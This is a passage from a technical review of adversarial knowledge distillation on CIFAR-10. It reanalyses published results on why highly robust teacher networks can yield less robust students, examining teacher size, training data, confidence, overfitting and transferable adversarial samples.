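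Lee and Chung print no correlation coefficient, but their full table is enough to calculate one. The correlation between the teachers' robustness and the students' mean robustness is −0.33. With only 15 teachers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.72 to 0.22. It includes zero, so the table doesn't establish that more robust teachers are worse, but it does make a strong positive correlation, which most people would expect, very unlikely. The negative correlation also depends heavily on two networks from a single source, a WRN-34-20 and the WRN-34-10 in the table, both trained with Low Temperature Distillation (LTD). They are among the least robust teachers and have the best students. Without them, the coefficient shrinks to −0.11. The teachers' clean accuracy doesn't predict student robustness any better, with a coefficient of −0.18 over all 15 teachers.

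The choice of teacher still matters a great deal. Averaged over methods, students' results differ by 10 points between the best and worst teachers. Averaged over teachers, the methods differ by only 4.4 points, from 45.18% for IAD to 49.57% for IGDM. The range tends to be wider for fifteen teachers than for six methods, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, is also larger for teachers (3.0 points) than for methods (2.1). Random variation between training runs is much smaller. Lee and Chung ran each method three times with two of the teachers and found standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.53.

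The teachers also rank very similarly across methods. The same three produce the best students under all six methods, and another three always produce the worst. Yet most papers in this field propose a new loss and test it with one teacher per dataset. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example, and its method improves on the strongest earlier one by 0.44 to 0.72 points.

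### Size across recipes and within them

The table does not show a simple capacity gap, in which the largest teachers would be the worst and teachers of about the student's size the safest. Four of the 15 teachers are WRN-28-10 networks of identical size, yet their students' average robustness ranges from 41.8% to 48.5%. Three are WRN-70-16 networks, which are seven times larger, and their students do better on the whole, at 46.4% to 50.2%. Students of the two smallest teachers average 45.4% and 46.7%. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the logarithm of teacher size and student robustness is 0.20, which is close to zero and positive, whereas a capacity gap would make it negative.

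The ResNet-18 teacher is the hardest case for the size explanation because the student has exactly the same architecture. The teacher has 55.54% robust accuracy, but the student trained from it with RSLAD reached only 45.33%. A capacity gap cannot explain this 10-point loss, since the teacher shows that a ResNet-18 can represent the more robust classifier. In the series by Zi and colleagues, the ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-18 teacher ended up slightly more robust than the teacher, although the training schedules differ between the two studies.

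Lee and Chung rightly conclude that capacity alone cannot account for their results. Their table also contains some evidence that size matters, but it shows up only when we compare teachers trained with the same recipe. The table includes three recipes at two sizes each.

| Recipe | Smaller teacher (%) | Its students (%) | Larger teacher (%) | Its students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million synthetic images | WRN-82-8, 71.59 | 46.51 | WRN-94-16, 73.71 | 43.17 |
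| 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18, 58.50 | 46.72 | WRN-28-10, 63.38 | 42.05 |
| LTD | WRN-34-10, 56.94 | 51.87 | WRN-34-20, 57.71 | 50.34 |

In all three, the larger teacher is more robust but has less robust students. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, adds a third teacher size to the second recipe, a WRN-70-16 with 66.10% robust accuracy. Averaged over five methods, the students' robust accuracy falls from 46.86% with the PreActResNet-18 teacher (13 million parameters) to 42.03% with the WRN-28-10 (36 million) and 40.68% with the WRN-70-16 (267 million).

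Three recipes are too few for much confidence, since three differences would all have the same sign by chance one time in four. Size and robustness also rise together within each recipe, so either could be responsible, or something else that rises with both. Still, this is the closest the published data come to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that size has some effect but that differences between recipes have a much larger one. A WRN-34-20 with 185 million parameters gives better students than a PreActResNet-18 with 13 million because LTD is a better recipe for teachers, despite any harm from the extra size.

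A smaller comparison by another group is compatible with this. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) trains a ResNet-18 student with two teachers at once, one accurate on clean images and one robust. Larger and better teachers did not improve the student. It did best with a small clean teacher, ResNet-56, and a robust WRN-34-10, rather than with pairs that included a more robust WRN-70-16. The comparison uses a measure that combines clean and robust accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about robustness alone.

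### Effective and ineffective teachers

Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students' mean exceeds the TRADES baseline by more than 3 points, and ineffective if the mean is more than 3 points below it. The WRN-70-16 with 64.20% and the two LTD networks are effective. The teachers with 73.71%, 63.38% and 61.55% are ineffective. The other nine fall in between, so the labels describe the extremes rather than two distinct kinds of teacher.

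Whether a teacher helps also depends on the distillation method. With ARD and AKD, only four of the 15 teachers each produce a student more robust than one trained with TRADES. The count is five with IAD, 11 with RSLAD, and 12 each with AdaAD and IGDM. In total, 48 of the 90 students beat the TRADES baseline. An engineer who tested only ARD would conclude that distilling from leaderboard models usually doesn't help, even though most of the same teachers do help with IGDM.

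The measured gain from distillation also depends on the baseline. Lee and Chung's 46.46% for TRADES is low compared with other laboratories' results for the same network. Zi and colleagues obtained 49.23% at the best checkpoint and 49.27% at the last, and Li and colleagues obtained 47.63%. Results for plain adversarial training vary even more, from 40.85% in Lee and Chung's experiments to 48.04% in Li and colleagues'. Against a TRADES baseline of 49.23%, only the three effective teachers would produce students that beat the baseline, and none would do so by 3 points.

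That would be unfair to the teachers, because a training setup that improves TRADES may improve distillation too. Li and colleagues' own results suggest it does. They ran RSLAD with a WRN-34-10 teacher whose robust accuracy is 54.33%, lower than that of any of Lee and Chung's 15 teachers, and their ResNet-18 student reached 51.49%. Only one of Lee and Chung's 15 RSLAD students did better. With a good setup, a weaker teacher can therefore produce a student at least as robust as most of those trained with stronger teachers.

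The "ineffective" label also fits poorly on other datasets. Lee and Chung apply it to every teacher in their main experiments, including one for CIFAR-100 and one for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, with a 42.66% teacher, the six methods average 22.18%, nearly the same as TRADES at 22.32%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a 31.30% teacher, all six methods beat TRADES, by 4.4 to 9.2 points. By the 3-point rule, the CIFAR-100 teacher is neutral and the Tiny-ImageNet teacher is clearly effective. The evidence that very robust teachers do worse than no teacher comes from CIFAR-10, where it also holds for a second student, MobileNetV2. Trained from either the 73.71% or the 63.38% teacher, MobileNetV2 scored between 41.03% and 44.83%, depending on the method, against 46.50% with TRADES.

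These students don't gain enough clean accuracy to make up for their lower robustness. With RSLAD, the ResNet-18 student of the 73.71% teacher has 84.28% clean accuracy, 1.6 points more than TRADES. But the student of the LTD WRN-34-20 has nearly the same clean accuracy, 84.12%, and is 6 points more robust.

### Nineteen teachers

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* extends the comparison to 19 teachers, the same 15 plus four more. It mainly uses ARD and again trains ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, but it plots the results instead of tabulating them. The teacher's entropy on training images that small networks fail to learn robustly predicts how robust the student will be, while the teacher's clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy do not.

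The paper describes the correlation between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and student performance as negative in one caption, absent in another, and weak or negligible in the text accompanying the second. These descriptions are compatible if the coefficient is negative but small. Lee and Chung's ARD results for the original 15 teachers give a coefficient of −0.28, and with 19 teachers it would have to reach about −0.46 to differ from zero at the 5% level. It is therefore safer to treat the leaderboard score as useless for choosing among these teachers than to prefer teachers with low scores.

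The four additional teachers also provide less evidence than four independent teachers would. According to RobustBench, two of them are networks already among the 19, with an extra operator called MeanSparse inserted after training. A third is the WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million synthetic images, and two earlier teachers were trained with the same recipe. These overlaps mean the 19 teachers are not independent, although statistical tests treat them as if they were.

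Both comparisons also cover a limited range of teacher robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* includes, by design, only teachers more robust than the student could become by ordinary adversarial training, and Lee and Chung's least robust teacher has 55.54% robust accuracy. Below that range, a more robust teacher helps the student. Maroto and colleagues ran AKD with three ResNet-18 teachers and a ResNet-18 student, so model size was constant.

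| Teacher's training | Student on CIFAR-10 (%) | Student on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.63 | 19.56 |
| Adversarial, with a fast single-step attack | 47.05 | 23.44 |
| Adversarial, with seven steps of PGD | 47.66 | 24.61 |
| No teacher | 46.99 | 19.67 |

On both datasets, the student's AutoAttack accuracy rises with the quality of the teacher's adversarial training. The gain over training without a teacher is under one point on CIFAR-10 and about 5 points on CIFAR-100. A teacher therefore needs some robustness, but past a certain level, additional robustness no longer predicts how robust the student will be.

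### How much of the failure happens late in training

Lee and Chung report results for the network at the end of training. Students of ineffective teachers show severe robust overfitting, so some of their deficit may develop only in the second half of training. The papers don't tabulate peak accuracy, but under PGD-20 it equals the final accuracy plus the reported drop.

With RSLAD, the 73.71% teacher's student finishes at 47.17%, 5.44 points below its peak of about 52.6%. The LTD WRN-34-20 teacher's RSLAD student finishes at 54.68%. Lee and Chung don't give the drop for this student, but the smaller LTD teacher's student lost only 0.15 points, so the WRN-34-20 teacher's student probably peaked a little under 55%. The gap between the 73.71% and WRN-34-20 teachers' students is 7.5 points at the end of training and a little over 2 at their peaks, so about 70% of the apparent harm from the most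 robust teacher is late overfitting. The 63.38% teacher's student does worse on both measures, finishing at 42.03%, 7.01 points below its peak of about 49.0%.

The same calculation works for five methods in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which compares two teachers, the WRN-70-16 (66.10% robust accuracy) and the LTD WRN-34-20 (57.71%). The table relies on the assumption that the paper measures the drop under PGD-20, as it does the final score.

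| Method | Final, 66.10% teacher | Final, 57.71% teacher | Peak, 66.10% teacher | Peak, 57.71% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.51 | 54.14 | 49.55 | 54.54 |
| IAD | 42.01 | 52.90 | 49.63 | 53.61 |
| RSLAD | 40.26 | 54.30 | 47.68 | 54.61 |
| AdaAD | 42.20 | 56.41 | 50.23 | 56.91 |
| IGDM | 46.33 | 57.09 | 51.39 | 57.80 |
| Average | 42.46 | 54.97 | 49.70 | 55.49 |

Here the average gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 5.8, so slightly more than half of it comes from late overfitting. The less robust teacher stays ahead by 4 to 7 points with every method. Stopping early would help a lot with a bad teacher (averaging the student's weights over the later epochs also helps), but it wouldn't make the bad teacher as useful as the good one.

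Early stopping might, however, remove the most striking part of the result, that some robust teachers are worse than none. Lee and Chung's TRADES network finishes at 48.81% under PGD-20, nearly 4 points below the peak of the 73.71% teacher's student. Comparing the two at their peaks requires TRADES's own peak, which Lee and Chung don't report. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, TRADES dropped only from 53.68% to 53.66% under a similar attack. But Lee and Chung's TRADES result is so much lower that their network may well have overfitted too. Publishing AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint for all 15 teachers and the baseline would settle this, and would require no new training if the checkpoints still exist.

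### Training data as a confounder

Published teachers differ in many ways at once, and the amount of training data is probably the most important difference that the comparisons do not control for. In April 2026 the three highest scores on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list were 73.71%, 73.10% and 71.59%. The first and third belong to networks trained on 300 million synthetic images, and the second to a modified version of the first. All of the top ten relied on at least 20 million synthetic images. The best network trained on CIFAR-10 alone scored 58.09%. Every teacher on the list with a higher score relied on extra data, so the list cannot be used to separate the effect of robustness from that of data.

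In Lee and Chung's comparison, student results follow the teachers' training data more neatly than the teachers' robustness or size. Students of the nine teachers trained on synthetic images average 45.6%. Students of the four trained on extra real images average 48.2%, all between 47.4% and 48.8%. The two LTD networks are the only teachers that used no extra images, and their students average 51.1%. Zi and colleagues' series also fits this pattern. All six students beat TRADES, and RobustBench lists even the two borrowed teachers as having used no extra data.

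This pattern is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the others. The two teachers without extra data share a recipe, LTD, which differs from most in training the teacher itself on soft labels. That alone could explain their success. The results do not follow the amount of synthetic data either. The teacher with 1 million synthetic images has some of the best students and the one with about 6 million has the worst, although that teacher also uses an unusual activation function.

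If extra data does matter, it may be because the student never sees it. The ResNet-18 teacher with 55.54% trained on CIFAR-10 and 10 million synthetic images. Its student had the same architecture but trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it scored 10 points lower. Lee and Chung did not try giving students the teacher's extra images. If students caught up after training on them, the gap would be due to a lack of data rather than a lack of capacity.

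Extra data may also affect the student by making the teacher more confident. A network trained on hundreds of millions of similar pictures can become nearly certain about the original training images, even under attack, and its soft labels then give the student little information beyond the true class. The comparison of 15 teachers can't separate this effect from a direct effect of data, because nobody has varied the data or the confidence while holding the other fixed. Confidence is much easier to vary than data, since an experimenter can change a teacher's soft labels without retraining it.

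## Teacher confidence under attack and student overfitting

Much of the evidence on teacher confidence comes from four of the 15 teachers that Lee and Chung compared, two that produced good students and two that produced poor ones. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 student from each with RSLAD, attacked the training images using the student's gradients, and recorded the entropy of the teacher's output on each attacked image. The first two teachers spread their probability over several classes, while the other two put much more of it on the true class.

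The poor students also overfit far more. In the table below, the late drop is the fall in a student's PGD-20 accuracy from its best epoch to its last, and the other accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. The entropies come from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which averages them over the training images that are hardest for small networks to classify under attack.

| Teacher | Teacher (%) | Teacher's entropy under attack | Student (%) | Student's late drop (points) |
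|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 1.906 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 1.582 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 0.872 | 44.07 | 5.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 0.198 | 41.08 | 7.01 |

A teacher entropy of 1.906 is equivalent to splitting probability evenly among 6.7 classes, and an entropy of 0.198 is equivalent to splitting it among 1.2.

The most useful comparison is between the WRN-70-16 and the WRN-28-10. Their own robustness differs by less than a point, but the WRN-70-16's student is almost 10 points more robust, even though that teacher is seven times larger. Neither teacher robustness nor a capacity gap can explain this difference. Teacher confidence can, but training data is also a possible explanation, since the WRN-28-10 trained on 100 times as many synthetic images.

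A teacher can be uncertain and still be correct. Lee and Chung found that the WRN-94-16 and the WRN-28-10 still classified 98.73% and 99.39% of training images correctly, respectively, under the student's attack. Even on the fifth of the images where it was least certain, each teacher was right more than 94% of the time. Lee and Chung do not report these figures for the two less confident teachers.

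The students' accuracy on training images suggests that the late drop doesn't come from a failure to learn the teacher's labels. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares students of two other teachers, averaged over five methods. With a very confident WRN-70-16 (entropy 0.059), students finished with 95.7% PGD accuracy on training images and 42.5% on test images. With the LTD WRN-34-20 (entropy 1.882), they finished with 83.1% and 55.0%. A student too small to copy its teacher should do badly on both sets of images, but the confident teacher's students did better on the training images and worse on the test images than the LTD teacher's students.

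### Splitting the student's error into bias and variance

To explain the link between confidence and overfitting, Lee and Chung borrow an idea from statistics. A model has high variance if its predictions would change a lot had it trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. They apply this to predictions under attack and split the student's expected cross-entropy, the adversarial risk, into three parts:

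$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-y\log y\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[y\log\frac{y}{\bar y}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y \parallel \hat y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training sample, $y$ is the true label of a test image $x$, and $\hat y$ is the student's output on $x$ under an attack that targets that student. The average output $\bar y$ is the geometric mean of $\hat y$ over students with different training samples, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

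The first term, intrinsic noise, is the uncertainty in the true label, which is zero on CIFAR-10 because every image has one hard label. The second, adversarial bias, is the distance between the true label and the average student prediction, so it reflects mistakes that students make regardless of which images they train on. The third, adversarial variance, is the typical distance between a single student's prediction and that average.

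Suppose two students trained on different images face an attack on the same picture of a cat. One assigns probability 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog, and the other does the reverse. Their average is an even split, so the bias is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Each student's divergence from the even split is 0.22, which is the variance. The bias and variance add up to the students' average cross-entropy, which is 0.92 when computed from unrounded values.

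Measuring this properly would take many students, each trained on a fresh dataset. Lee and Chung instead split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves and train a student on each half with the same teacher. They attack each student separately on the test images and compute how far the two students' outputs are from their average. They repeat this with another random split, so each teacher's figure comes from four students. The table also gives their results with more repeats and with smaller subsets.

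| Teacher | Halves, two repeats | Halves, five repeats | Fifths, two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD WRN-34-10 | 0.0059 | 0.0060 | 0.0168 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.0267 | 0.0275 | 0.0694 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.0834 | 0.0805 | 0.1588 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.3058 | 0.3061 | 0.6448 |

More repeats hardly change the estimates. Smaller subsets raise all of them, as expected when each student sees fewer images, but the order of the teachers stays the same. Ranking the teachers by their entropies or by their students' late drops gives the same order.

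However, the variance also depends on how confident the students are. If one student in the example had given 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog, and the other had given the reverse, they would still disagree about the class and the bias would still be 0.69, but the variance would be only 0.02, a tenth of what it was. Students that learn from soft labels tend to give softer outputs, so their variance will be lower even if their decisions are no more stable. The late drop in accuracy is better evidence because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

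### Making a good teacher more confident

To change confidence alone, Lee and Chung took the WRN-70-16 with 64.20% robust accuracy, one of the good teachers, and mixed the true label into its output:

$$t_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\, e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is the hard label. At $\alpha=0$ the student learns from the unmodified teacher, and at $\alpha=1$ from the hard label alone. If the teacher gives 0.60 to cat, 0.20 to dog and 0.025 to each of the other classes, then $\alpha=0.5$ turns these into 0.80, 0.10 and 0.0125. As they raised $\alpha$, the student's adversarial variance rose at every step. Their plot of these runs and the four teachers shows more overfitting where the variance is higher.

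This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four teachers. The network that produces the labels never changes, so its size, training data and robustness can't explain the result. The relative probabilities of the wrong classes don't change either. In the example, dog is eight times as likely as truck before and after. Only the total probability on the wrong classes falls. The experiment also changes the label the student learns from, whereas a teacher's entropy on attacked images matters for an RSLAD student only as a sign of how confident the teacher is on clean ones.

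When the teacher's output is exactly the hard label, the KL divergence in RSLAD becomes the cross-entropy, and RSLAD becomes ordinary adversarial training with PGD. A very confident teacher should therefore produce a student about as robust as one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Lee and Chung's results match this closely. Averaged over three runs, ordinary adversarial training gives a ResNet-18 an AutoAttack accuracy of 40.85%. With the 63.38% teacher, the most confident of the four, ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AKD give between 40.57% and 40.95%. For MobileNetV2, the figures are 41.54% without a teacher and 41.47% to 41.78% with this teacher.

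So the statement that some robust teachers are worse than none needs qualifying. The most confident one is worse than TRADES, but it's no worse than adversarial training on hard labels, because its labels are practically hard. (*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proves a version of this equivalence for a simple network.)

Lee and Chung do not report the opposite experiment, in which a confident teacher is softened. It would take little compute to raise the temperature of the 73.71% teacher until its average entropy matched that of the LTD network. If its student then reached 50% or more, confidence would explain nearly all of the failure. If the student stayed near 44%, the teacher's small probabilities on the wrong classes would have to be uninformative as well as small.

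### Two teachers from one training run

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* contains a second controlled experiment, in which the teacher and student have the same architecture. Both teachers are checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained by ordinary adversarial training for 200 epochs. One is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, typically from between epochs 100 and 120, and the other is the final checkpoint, which has overfitted. Each teaches a new ResNet-18 with ARD. The student of the best checkpoint overfits less than the original network did, and the student of the final checkpoint loses more of its robustness late in training.

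The two teachers differ only in how long they trained. They have the same size, training images and recipe, and neither is larger than its student, which rules out a capacity gap in size and any effect of extra data.

Two explanations remain. The last checkpoint may be the worse teacher because it fits the training images more closely and is therefore probably more confident about them, or because it is less robust on test images. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the more robust teacher is the better one here. The result also comes from a single training run and appears only as a plot, so it supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of its size. Measuring the entropy of both checkpoints' predictions, and softening the last checkpoint's until the two matched, would separate the effect of confidence from that of robustness.

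Cho and Hariharan provide some of the missing evidence, though from ordinary distillation. Stopping the teacher's training early made the teacher less accurate but helped its student. They did not test either network under attack.

### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

Lee and Chung go further than blaming confidence. They argue that the main cause of failure is a shortage of what they call transferable adversarial samples. These are training images on which the student's attack changes the teacher's output in much the same way as the teacher's own attack does. If $\delta_S$ is the change that an attack on the student finds, and $\delta_T$ the change that an attack on the teacher finds, an image $x$ is transferable when

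$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\parallel T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\parallel T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

The teacher's output on an adversarial image crafted against the student is at least as close to its output on one crafted against the teacher as to its output on the clean image.

For example, a teacher might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to cat, dog and everything else on a clean picture of a cat. Attacking the teacher directly changes these to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If an attack crafted against the student changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, their divergence is 0.32 from the clean output and 0.02 from the output under direct attack, so the image is transferable. If it changes them only to 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, the divergences are 0.003 and 0.33, and the image is not transferable.

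In both cases the teacher still predicts "cat". A transferable image doesn't have to fool the teacher, and most don't. The student's attack changes the 73.71% teacher's output enough to make 19.9% of training images transferable, but that teacher misclassifies only 1.3% of them under the attack.

The share of transferable images varies widely between teachers. It is 0.149 for the WRN-28-10 with 63.38% robust accuracy, 0.199 for the teacher with 73.71%, 0.677 for the WRN-70-16 and 0.981 for the LTD WRN-34-10. Across all 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of 0.94 with the mean AutoAttack accuracy of the six students, calculated from the published table (95% confidence interval about 0.81 to 0.98). The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy has a correlation of −0.33 with the same student mean.

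Confidence and transferability are related but distinct. Lee and Chung tested how well the entropy of the 63.38% teacher's output under the student's attack identifies the transferable images. In a random pair of one transferable and one non-transferable image, the transferable one has the higher entropy about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Cause or by-product

A correlation of 0.94 is unusually high for this field, but calculating the share of attacks that transfer requires a trained student. A successful student's attacks may transfer well because it has learned to respond to images as its teacher does. The high share would then be a result of successful distillation rather than its cause.

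Several results fit that reading. The share can change even when the teacher stays the same. For the 73.71% teacher, 9.7% of training images were transferable after 90 epochs in one experiment, compared with 19.9% in the main comparison. Giving more weight to images on which that teacher is uncertain raised the share from 19.9% to 32.6%. Lee and Chung also kept the 63.38% teacher and varied the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget during the student's training. Stronger attacks gave both a higher share and a more robust student, and the correlation between the two was again 0.94. Since only the strength of the training attacks changed, the share may have risen simply because the student became more robust.

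In the 15-teacher table, however, the shares correlate more strongly with the accuracy of the ARD students (0.95) than with that of the RSLAD students (0.90), even though the shares come from students trained with RSLAD. If they merely reflected how well those particular students had turned out, they should predict the RSLAD students' accuracy best. The shares must therefore contain information about the teacher that holds for other students too. That information could still be the teacher's confidence, with transferability as one of its effects.

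In the most direct test, Lee and Chung trained students with RSLAD for 90 epochs, using the 73.71% teacher and all 50,000 images. They then sorted the images into transferable and non-transferable groups, kept this split fixed, and continued training on only one of the groups.

| Images after epoch 90 | Number | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28 | 44.42 |
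| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93 | 43.05 |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70 | 44.00 |

The transferable images are clearly more useful per image, since training on them alone, a tenth of the training set, gives nearly the same robustness as training on all of it. But if the other 45,161 images were the main cause of the failure, removing them should have raised robustness a great deal. Instead, the student ended slightly less robust than the one trained on all the images, and it remained 8 points behind the student of the LTD WRN-34-10. Lee and Chung attribute this to the small number of images left, which is plausible because adversarial training needs a lot of data. A control trained on 4,839 randomly chosen images would show how much robustness is lost by using fewer images. Without it, the test shows that transferable images are more useful than the others, but not that a shortage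 of them causes the failure.

There is also a theoretical argument. Lee and Chung subtract the right side of the inequality from the left to get a transferability score, and prove that

$$\text{score}(x) \ge H\big(T(x+\delta_S)\big) + \ln m,$$

where $m$ is the smallest probability that the teacher gives any class under its own attack. An image is transferable if its score is zero or more, so higher entropy seems to make transferability more likely. They acknowledge that the bound is empty for very confident teachers, whose $m$ is close to zero. The problem is more general than that. With ten classes, the entropy is at most $\ln 10$, and the smallest probability is at most one tenth, so $\ln m$ is at most $-\ln 10$. The right side is therefore never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the teacher gives every class the same probability under both attacks. For any teacher that has learned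 anything, the bound can't prove that an image is transferable.

RSLAD poses another problem for the causal claim. It uses only the teacher's outputs on clean images, so a teacher's poor response to the student's attack can't misdirect an RSLAD student, although it could misdirect one trained with AdaAD or IGDM. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, takes a similar view, describing the lack of transferable images, among other indicators of failure, as "symptoms rather than causes". The share of transferable images is a good way to recognise a bad teacher after training a student from it, but the mixing experiment makes confidence the more likely cause.

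### The training of the LTD teachers

The two LTD networks produce the best students in the comparison, and their training goes a long way towards explaining why they are so uncertain. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argue that hard labels are wrong for ambiguous pictures, such as a vehicle that looks partly like a car and partly like a truck. They therefore start with an ordinary, non-robust network of the same architecture, which classifies at least 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They soften its outputs with a temperature $\tau$ and use them in place of the hard labels while training the robust network $f$:

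$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T^{\tau}(x), f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\parallel f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary network and $\lambda$ is about 6. This is TRADES with softer targets. The network that later serves as a teacher in adversarial distillation is therefore a kind of student too. Its loss is lowest when it reproduces a soft label, so becoming certain does not reduce the loss.

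Chen and Lee raise the temperature only for the label source. They keep the robust network at a temperature of 1 in both training and use to avoid a problem with defensive distillation. That older method also raised the trained network's temperature during training and then lowered it for use, which inflated the logits and hid the gradients from attackers without making the network robust.

They also tested how soft the labels should be, using a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

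| Labels | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (plain TRADES) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 84.51 | 54.38 |
| $\tau = 3$ | 85.48 | 55.03 |
| $\tau = 5$ | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| $\tau = 8$ | 85.23 | 54.63 |
| $\tau = 10$ | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| $\tau = 12$ | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| $\tau = 15$ | 94.72 | 0.00 |

Moderately softening the labels makes the network that learns from them about 2 points more robust, but raising the temperature from 10 to 15 leaves it with no robustness, although it appeared to resist almost every attack during training. Chen and Lee attribute this collapse to irrelevant classes receiving too much probability.

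The LTD networks on RobustBench also use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. AWP could therefore contribute to their students' success. Chen and Lee list a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP and hard labels, without extra data, that has 56.17% robust accuracy, compared with 56.90% for their network trained with AWP and LTD. Lee and Chung's 15 teachers do not include the hard-label network. Distilling from both networks would come close to isolating the effect of soft labels in the teacher's training, since their architecture, data and robustness are almost the same.

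### Softened teachers in ordinary distillation

The success of the LTD teachers seems to conflict with a well-known result from distillation without attacks. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that training a teacher on softened labels made it more accurate but worse at teaching. The paper used label smoothing, which turns the hard label $y$ into $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha/K$ for $K$ classes.

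Müller and colleagues trained a teacher with hard labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its test error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student had a higher error of 0.91%. They then distilled a ResNet-56 into AlexNet, an older and simpler network, on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing again improved the teacher, but the students of teachers trained with it did no better than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse.

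They attribute this to the pattern of the labels. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, every picture of a cat has the target 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class, whether the cat looks more like a dog or a frog. A teacher that learns these targets well gives nearly the same output for every cat, so its labels lose the information about which other classes a picture resembles, which is what makes soft labels useful. LTD's soft labels come from a trained network, so they still differ from picture to picture. A teacher's uncertainty can evidently be informative or uninformative, and average entropy doesn't distinguish the two.

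However, soft labels seem to help in adversarial training even when the softness carries no information about the image. In Zi and colleagues' comparison of label sources, a student trained with plain label smoothing, which softens every image's label by the same formula, had 5 points more robust accuracy than one trained on the nearly hard labels of an ordinary network.

The likely reason is that overfitting is a much bigger problem under attack. In *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021) apply the split into noise, bias and variance to ordinary distillation, and argue that soft labels lower variance but raise bias. They counted the training images on which the pull towards lower variance outweighs the pull towards lower bias. On CIFAR-100, with a temperature of 6, there were 17,408 such images with a normal teacher, whose student reached 75.10%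 accuracy, and 24,538 with a label-smoothed teacher, whose student reached 74.46%. On clean images, where students overfit little, the extra reduction in variance doesn't make up for the added bias. Adversarial training can lose 7 points to late overfitting, so the same trade-off can be worthwhile there.

Other work on label smoothing fits this account. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that smoothed teachers harm their students. It reports that these students have a higher loss on the training images but similar or better accuracy on new ones, which is consistent with protection from overfitting. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes much of the disagreement to temperature. It finds that a smoothed teacher becomes ineffective when distillation also uses a high temperature, because the student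 then confuses similar classes. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the smoothed teacher's student also falls further behind as the temperature rises, by 0.17 points at a temperature of 2, 0.33 at 4 and 0.64 at 6. If this carries over to adversarial distillation, no single temperature will suit every teacher. The 73.71% network may need considerable softening, but the LTD networks may need none because they learned from softened labels.

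## Training images that a small network cannot learn robustly

A teacher's certainty may do more harm on some training images than on others, which its average confidence cannot show. Lee and Chung ended their first study with the guess that a small group of very hard images does the damage, because a student can match a confident teacher on them only by memorising. Their later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identifies such images and tests how they affect the student.

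### Sixty networks per architecture

Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods have no teacher: ordinary adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES. The other four use ARD, each with a different teacher: the LTD WRN-34-10, the WRN-70-16 (64.20% robust accuracy), the WRN-94-16 (73.71%) and the WRN-28-10 (63.38%). They kept each network from its best epoch to avoid the effects of late overfitting, and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten steps of PGD. They call an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

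| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Wrong in all 60 networks | Right in all 60 | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
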